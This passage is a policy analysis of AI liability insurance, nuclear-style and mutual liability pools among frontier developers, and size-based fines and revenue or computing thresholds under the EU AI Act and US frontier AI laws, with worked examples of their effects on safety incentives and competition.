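Small deployers may also recover little from their model suppliers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees of the previous 12 months. Other model suppliers offer similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A start-up that paid $50,000 in fees over those 12 months could recover no more than that from its supplier, even if a fault in the model left it owing $10 million. It would need insurance for the rest, but insurers are gaining the right to exclude such liability from their policies.

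A law that required full cover today could therefore do much of the damage to competition that its critics fear. If no insurer will sell $100 million of cover to a start-up, only developers with $100 million of their own can comply, and the requirement becomes a minimum asset rule. Large developers would also gain if the law let them insure through captives (insurers they own). A legislature could avoid this damage to competition by requiring no more cover than insurers will sell, and raising the requirement as the market grows. The developer with $20 million would take the precaution once its premiums and its own losses reflected $62.5 million of harm, which would require about $43 million of extra cover. Specialist insurers already offer that much to some customers.

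### Whether insurers make developers safer

These calculations assume that an insurer will check for the precaution and reward it. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, is the closest precedent, and its record is poor. CSIS reports that Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University reviewed it in 2025 for lessons about AI. They found that insurers competed on price and coverage rather than on improving security. The insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, they may have helped finance more attacks.

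EconoFact is somewhat more positive, and says that insurers gave better security advice as they gathered more data. But CSIS estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers couldn't see inside their customers' systems, so a company with excellent security had no easy way to prove it and earn a lower premium.

Insurance has worked better where precautions are easier to inspect. An earlier version of Boomhower's paper cites a study by Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, who found fewer leaks from underground storage tanks in seven states after the tanks' owners had to buy private insurance. Testing a tank for leaks is much easier than testing whether an AI model will help someone build a weapon.

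CSIS wants the government to collect reports of AI incidents and license independent bodies to verify developers' safeguards. This would move the market from Shavell's case where insurers can't observe how much care developers take towards the one where they can. Verification could also help entrants, because a start-up that passed one respected assessment could show the result to every insurer and customer, but an expensive assessment would make entry harder.

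*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insuring frontier developers reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout argues that this is most likely for catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, because ordinary market pressure does least to prevent them. Insurers can do less about routine product accidents because developers already have reasons to avoid them.

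Trout therefore thinks a broad requirement with low limits would achieve little. He prefers one that covers only catastrophic risks from a few major developers, bars them from relying on captives alone, and encourages them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. A single insurer wouldn't have to cut its prices or standards to win business, and it would keep the full benefit of any safety research it paid for. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though the company didn't fund the research.

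Start-ups that build applications would escape this requirement, but a new frontier developer would have to buy insurance from a company owned by its established rivals.

### The nuclear pool

The American nuclear industry has shared its largest risks for decades under the Price-Anderson Act. Congress passed the Act in 1957, after private insurers made clear that they wouldn't fully cover nuclear power at any price the electricity companies could pay, and has since extended it to 2065. The operator of each large reactor buys a set amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute, up to a limit for each reactor. With about a hundred reactors, a contribution of $100 million per reactor would raise $10 billion.

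The pool provides much more money than one operator could. It also caps the industry's total liability under the Act, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any greater loss. An operator that pays only part of the cost of its own accident has less reason to prevent it, so the scheme depends heavily on a regulator that inspects the reactors.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for compulsory insurance for AI developers, similar to that for nuclear plant operators. CSIS doubts that the nuclear system would transfer easily to AI. Reactors are at known sites, one federal agency supervises them, and an accident happens at one plant. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, and it might be hard to establish which losses came from the same fault. CSIS instead wants Congress to prepare a scheme in which private insurers pay for losses up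 to a certain level and the government covers part of the rest.

There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so each would have to contribute much more. Electricity companies in 1957 had little to gain from keeping one another out because they mostly sold power in separate areas, whereas AI developers sell to the same customers.

### Making frontier developers pay for one another

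Friedman proposes a pool with no private insurance that pays first. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest. Riskier companies would pay more, under a formula based on figures such as computing power and AI revenue. Friedman's proposal is modeled on the state funds that charge other insurers to pay an insolvent insurer's customers.

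Shared liability is meant to give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. The developer in the earlier example, with $500 billion to lose, skipped a $100 million precaution against a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a $16 trillion pandemic because the precaution would have saved it only $25 million. If four other developers, each also with $500 billion, had to cover what it couldn't pay, the precaution would save each of the five $25 million, or $125 million in total. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $20 million, which is $5 million less than it would save.

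The other four have to know about the precaution and be able to insist on it. Otherwise, the developer's own incentive is no stronger than before. Friedman expects them to agree on audits and safety standards, share tools for controlling AI systems, and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

Sharing liability could make a developer more careless, since others will pay for part of the damage. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the others pay only after the developer has exhausted its own assets. But this could destroy a company whose staff are best placed to contain the disaster. He therefore also considers making the others pay once the damage passes a fixed threshold, with the developer repaying them over time.

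A harder problem is that one disaster could ruin every member of the pool. If a pandemic led governments to restrict AI, all five developers might lose 80% of their value at once. They would then have $500 billion between them, and the precaution would save them only $25 million in total. The scheme is more promising when people blame a loss of a few hundred billion dollars on one company than when a loss turns them against the whole industry.

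### Restraining rivals or excluding them

Suppose a sixth developer with $2 billion wants to enter, and its model is exactly as risky as the others. It can't lose more than $2 billion, so sharing liability for the five incumbents' disasters would cost it at most about $1 million a year on average, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But the incumbents would also have to cover up to $2.5 trillion if the new developer caused a disaster. At a one in 10,000 chance per year, that would cost them up to $250 million a year on average.

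Shared liability would therefore give incumbents a strong reason to keep small developers out, even if they had no interest in reducing competition. Some of that pressure would be useful, because the entrant in this example adds $1.6 billion a year of expected harm and somebody should ask whether its model is worth that. But the incumbents would also gain the entrant's customers by excluding it, and an outsider couldn't easily tell which motive had led them to do so.

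The incumbents could exclude the entrant without refusing it outright. A mutual could charge the entrant $250 million a year, demand tests that only a large company could afford, or take months to approve each release. Inspectors from rival companies would also see the entrant's unreleased work. The incumbents might be lenient with one another, since victims would still bear any loss beyond what the pool could pay.

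Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be lawful under existing antitrust law, which forbids competitors from conspiring against rivals, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. A broad exemption would take away an entrant's main legal protection against the mutual. A narrower one could allow developers to share test results and safety tools but not to agree on prices or refuse to deal with a newcomer. Sharing tools could help entrants by giving them the results of safety research they couldn't afford to do themselves.

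Rivals have a reason to pay for inspections of one another even if someone else carries them out. An independent assessor could apply published standards to every developer and keep each one's secrets, and developers could appeal its decisions to a regulator. The mutual would have to accept any developer that passed, and the government could cover whatever part of the risk a small member couldn't afford to insure. Taxpayers, rather than incumbents or victims, would then bear some of the cost of keeping frontier development open to new companies.

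## Penalties and duties that depend on company size

Governments can also try to protect small developers by imposing smaller fines and fewer duties on them. A fine can be a percentage of a company's yearly revenue, so that the same violation costs a large company more. A law can also set a lower maximum fine for small companies, or impose a duty, such as an annual audit, only on developers above a certain revenue or computing threshold. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on percentage fines and lower maximum fines for small companies, while American states rely mainly on thresholds.

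### Fines under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Chapter XII* sets three levels of maximum fine, each with a percentage of worldwide turnover and a fixed amount.

| Violation | Percentage | Fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as selling an app designed to make fake nude images of real people without their consent | 7% | €35m |
| Most other duties | 3% | €15m |
| Giving regulators incorrect or misleading information | 1% | €7.5m |

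For a large company, the maximum is whichever amount is higher, and for a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), it is whichever is lower. An SME has fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million, according to the European Parliament (2026).

An SME with €50 million in turnover would therefore owe at most €1.5 million for most violations. Under the original Act, hiring its 250th employee would have raised that maximum to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME category but aren't yet large. The change doesn't cover prohibited practices, so the 250th hire would still raise the company's maximum for those from €3.5 million to €35 million.

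The EU created the mid-cap category to spare growing companies a "sudden and dramatic increase" in administrative burdens, according to the Council of the European Union. For most violations, the jump in fines now comes later, when a company outgrows that category. The jump disappears only if turnover has reached €500 million by then, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million.

Developers of general-purpose models face a separate maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101*: 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with no reduction for small companies. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026 and can also order a developer to reduce a model's risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

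### American thresholds

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

| Law or bill | Who has the heavier duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
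|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over $500m in revenue | $1m per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Over $500m in revenue | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over $500m in revenue | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Over $500m in revenue | $1m per violation per day | Discussion draft, 2026 |
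| FRONTIER Act | Over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over 36 months | $1m per violation per day | Introduced in July 2026 |

New York's original law covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. An amendment in 2026 replaced that test with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that California had also reduced its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while SB 53 was still a bill.

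Smaller frontier developers have some duties too. In New York, they must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. But the penalties in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* apply only to large developers. California's do too, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, only Illinois requires annual audits. These begin in 2028, and a developer that first becomes large after that has 90 days before the requirement applies.

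The draft Great American AI Act would require developers of frontier models to publish reports on those models if their annual revenue exceeds $50 million, and to undergo audits if it exceeds $500 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could endanger entrepreneurs' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). However, the $500 million threshold would exempt most entrepreneurs' companies from the audits.

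The draft's sponsors developed part of it into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill adds a tier of "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Independent organisations would assess whether these developers' safeguards were adequate. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that House committees received the bill in July.

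### What two developers could owe

Suppose one developer has $10 million in revenue and another has $10 billion. Both have trained a frontier model, and the smaller one is an SME. Treating a euro as equal to a dollar, their maximum penalties under the European and New York laws are:

| Rule | $10m developer | Share of revenue | $10bn developer | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, prohibited practice | $0.7m | 7% | $700m | 7% |
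| EU, most other duties | $0.3m | 3% | $300m | 3% |
| EU, general-purpose model duties | $15m | 150% | $300m | 3% |
| New York, first violation | None | – | $1m | 0.01% |
| New York, later violation | None | – | $3m | 0.03% |

The EU's reduction for SMEs protects the small developer from the fixed amounts but leaves it facing the same percentage of revenue as the large one. There is no reduction for breaches of the general-purpose model duties, where the small developer's maximum fine is 50 times as large a share of its revenue as the large developer's. The Commission has to consider proportionality, so it is unlikely to fine a start-up $15 million for a minor lapse, but an investor deciding whether to fund a small European model developer can't rule that out.

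The state penalties are too small to have much effect on concentration. The $10 billion developer earns $1 million in less than an hour, so a first fine in New York gives it little reason to comply. Its reputation and the threat of other lawsuits probably matter more.

Daily penalties can reverse the comparison. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a violation of the reporting rules could cost any frontier developer $1 million a day. The smaller developer would owe a year's revenue after ten days, and the larger one after 27 years. The draft Great American AI Act would have exempted the smaller developer because it applied only above $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The EU's daily penalties for AI systems that its AI Office supervises can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about $1,400 a day for the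 smaller developer and $1.4 million for the larger one.

### When turnover is a good guide to harm

For deterrence, a fine should equal the harm divided by the chance that the company has to pay. If R is turnover and t is the percentage, a turnover-based fine gives the right incentive when

t × R = H / q

With t fixed by law, this can hold for companies of every size only if H/q grows in proportion to turnover. Harm from a privacy breach may come close to meeting that condition. If every customer brings in $100 and suffers $3 of harm when a chatbot leaks their messages, and regulators catch every leak, a fine of 3% of turnover equals the harm whether the developer has a thousand customers or a million.

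Fines based on revenue don't match the harm when a single misuse of a model causes the same harm however many customers its developer has. In the running example, where the precaution cuts the yearly chance of harm from 10% to 2%, suppose that every harm leads to a fine of 3% of revenue but no damages. The precaution would be worth $24 million to the developer with $10 billion in revenue and only $24,000 to the one with $10 million. The larger developer would spend up to three times the $8 million of expected harm that the precaution prevents, and the smaller one would spend almost nothing.

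Worldwide turnover also includes revenue from products that have nothing to do with AI. A company that earns $10 billion from advertising could owe $300 million over an AI product with $100 million in sales, while a specialist with the same product and no other business could owe at most $15 million. This favours the specialist, but it may discourage a large company from entering a market that another large company dominates.

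The better argument for turnover-based fines is that the profit from breaking a rule often grows with sales. Suppose a manipulative design raises a developer's profit by 2% of turnover. That is worth $200,000 to a developer with $10 million in turnover and $200 million to one with $10 billion. A fixed fine of $1 million would deter only the smaller developer, whereas a fine of 3% of turnover would deter both if violators were always caught. If regulators caught only half of violations, the expected fine would be 1.5% of turnover, which is too little to deter either.

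All these percentages are maximums. When setting a fine, regulators must consider the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, and the company's gains, size and market share under the EU AI Act. A regulator can therefore keep a large company's fine close to the harm it did, but can't fine a small company more than the maximum even if the harm was greater.

### Lower fines and weaker incentives

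Small companies often have too few assets to be deterred by large damages, and a lower maximum fine weakens their incentives further. Suppose a developer with $10 million in revenue and $20 million in assets could take a precaution that costs $1 million and reduces its chance of being fined by 8 percentage points. The precaution would be worth $1.2 million to the developer if the fine were $15 million, but only $24,000 if the fine were limited to $300,000. The developer would therefore take the precaution only under the higher fine.

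Reducing penalties for smaller developers weakens deterrence less if victims can also sue, because the prospect of paying damages gives developers a separate reason to take care. It weakens deterrence more when nobody is likely to sue, such as when a developer fails to label AI-generated images.

A $15 million fine would probably close a company with $10 million in revenue, even if its only mistake was misreading a new law. The fear of such a fine may keep careful entrants out of the market. Regulators can reduce this problem and still deter violations by starting with a warning, which the AI Act allows, or by ordering the company to fix its product. An order to withdraw a dangerous product also deters start-ups, because it threatens their future profits.

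A market can become more concentrated even when small companies face lower fines. The GDPR's largest fines rise with turnover, yet concentration among websites' vendors rose at first because websites dropped small vendors to protect themselves.

### Staying below a threshold

A size threshold gives companies a reason to stay small. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studies France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. It uses data on French companies from 1995 to 2007 and a model in which more capable managers run larger companies. A company that would otherwise have 55 employees may stop at 49, while one that would have 500 accepts the cost of the rules.

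Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost companies the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. For a company with 50 employees who each cost €50,000 a year, that is €57,500 a year. In an earlier version of the study, which used data from 2002 to 2007, they found that small companies gained from the rules, workers lost the most, and large companies lost somewhat less. The overall loss was below 1% of GDP if wages could adjust freely, but above 5% if they couldn't fall.

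A size threshold can move business towards small companies and still do little for competition, because a company that stops growing at 49 employees won't challenge an incumbent. The French rules cover a whole economy and are tied to the number of employees, so their cost is weak evidence about the effects of a threshold for frontier developers.

Fast-growing AI developers have much less reason to stop growing. Suppose the duties above $500 million in revenue cost $5 million a year, and a developer keeps 20% of its revenue as profit. The developer would need another $25 million in annual revenue to cover the cost. If its revenue doubles every year, it would add that much in less than four weeks. The EU's SME limits seem more likely to influence decisions, because they affect smaller and slower-growing companies.

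A developer could instead try to divide its business into subsidiaries, but this wouldn't help under the state laws, which add together the revenue of companies under common control. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains this for California, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) does so for Illinois. The FRONTIER Act, however, counts companies linked by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly.

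Licensing is harder to police. In New York, companies that only license, host or build on someone else's model aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Suppose a developer trains a model and licenses it to an independent company, which earns $2 billion from it and pays the developer $400 million. The developer is below the $500 million threshold and the licensee isn't a frontier developer, so neither has the heavier duties. A developer wouldn't give up $1.6 billion in sales just to avoid an audit, but it might choose this arrangement for other reasons. The FRONTIER Act's lower tier would still cover this developer if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months.

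### Revenue, computing or capability

The best argument for a revenue threshold is that a company can check it at almost no cost. A start-up with $10 million in revenue knows that it is exempt without hiring a lawyer or paying for tests. The exemption matters most for duties with fixed costs. An audit and related work costing $5 million would take 1% of a developer's revenue at the $500 million threshold, but half at $10 million. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Great American AI Act contrasts the draft with a California law, AB 2013, which has no size threshold and so requires even start-ups and open-source developers to publish summaries of their training data.

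Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion but sells nothing could train a very dangerous model and stay below every revenue threshold in these laws. The same is true of a developer that gives its model away. State thresholds use the previous calendar year's revenue, so a new developer that earned $3 billion in its first year wouldn't count as large until its second.

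Computing tracks capability more closely and is almost as easy to measure, but a fixed threshold becomes less accurate as the technology improves. Only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations by mid-2026, and analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Many of those models may be well behind the frontier. Better methods may also let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. New York's original RAISE Act defined distillation, but the amended law does not.

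The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review its computing and revenue thresholds every two years so that the thresholds cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. But officials could only raise them. If a cheaper training method made small models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

A capability threshold would apply to any model that could, for example, give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Its great advantage is that it targets the source of the harm. A developer, whatever its size, would have to protect a dangerous model but wouldn't have to pay for safeguards on a harmless one. The threshold would also give companies no reason to stay small or divide their business.

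Capability thresholds require somebody to test the model, and testing is another fixed cost. A developer that tests its own model may choose easy tests or stop looking when it finds nothing. New York's law already relies partly on capability thresholds, but each large developer sets its own, and smaller developers don't have to set any.

A legislature could reduce these problems by using computing or total AI spending to decide which models must be tested, and then using the test results to decide which safeguards the developer must adopt. This would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue but still exempt an application start-up that trains no large model. If the government ran the tests, small developers would avoid most of the cost.
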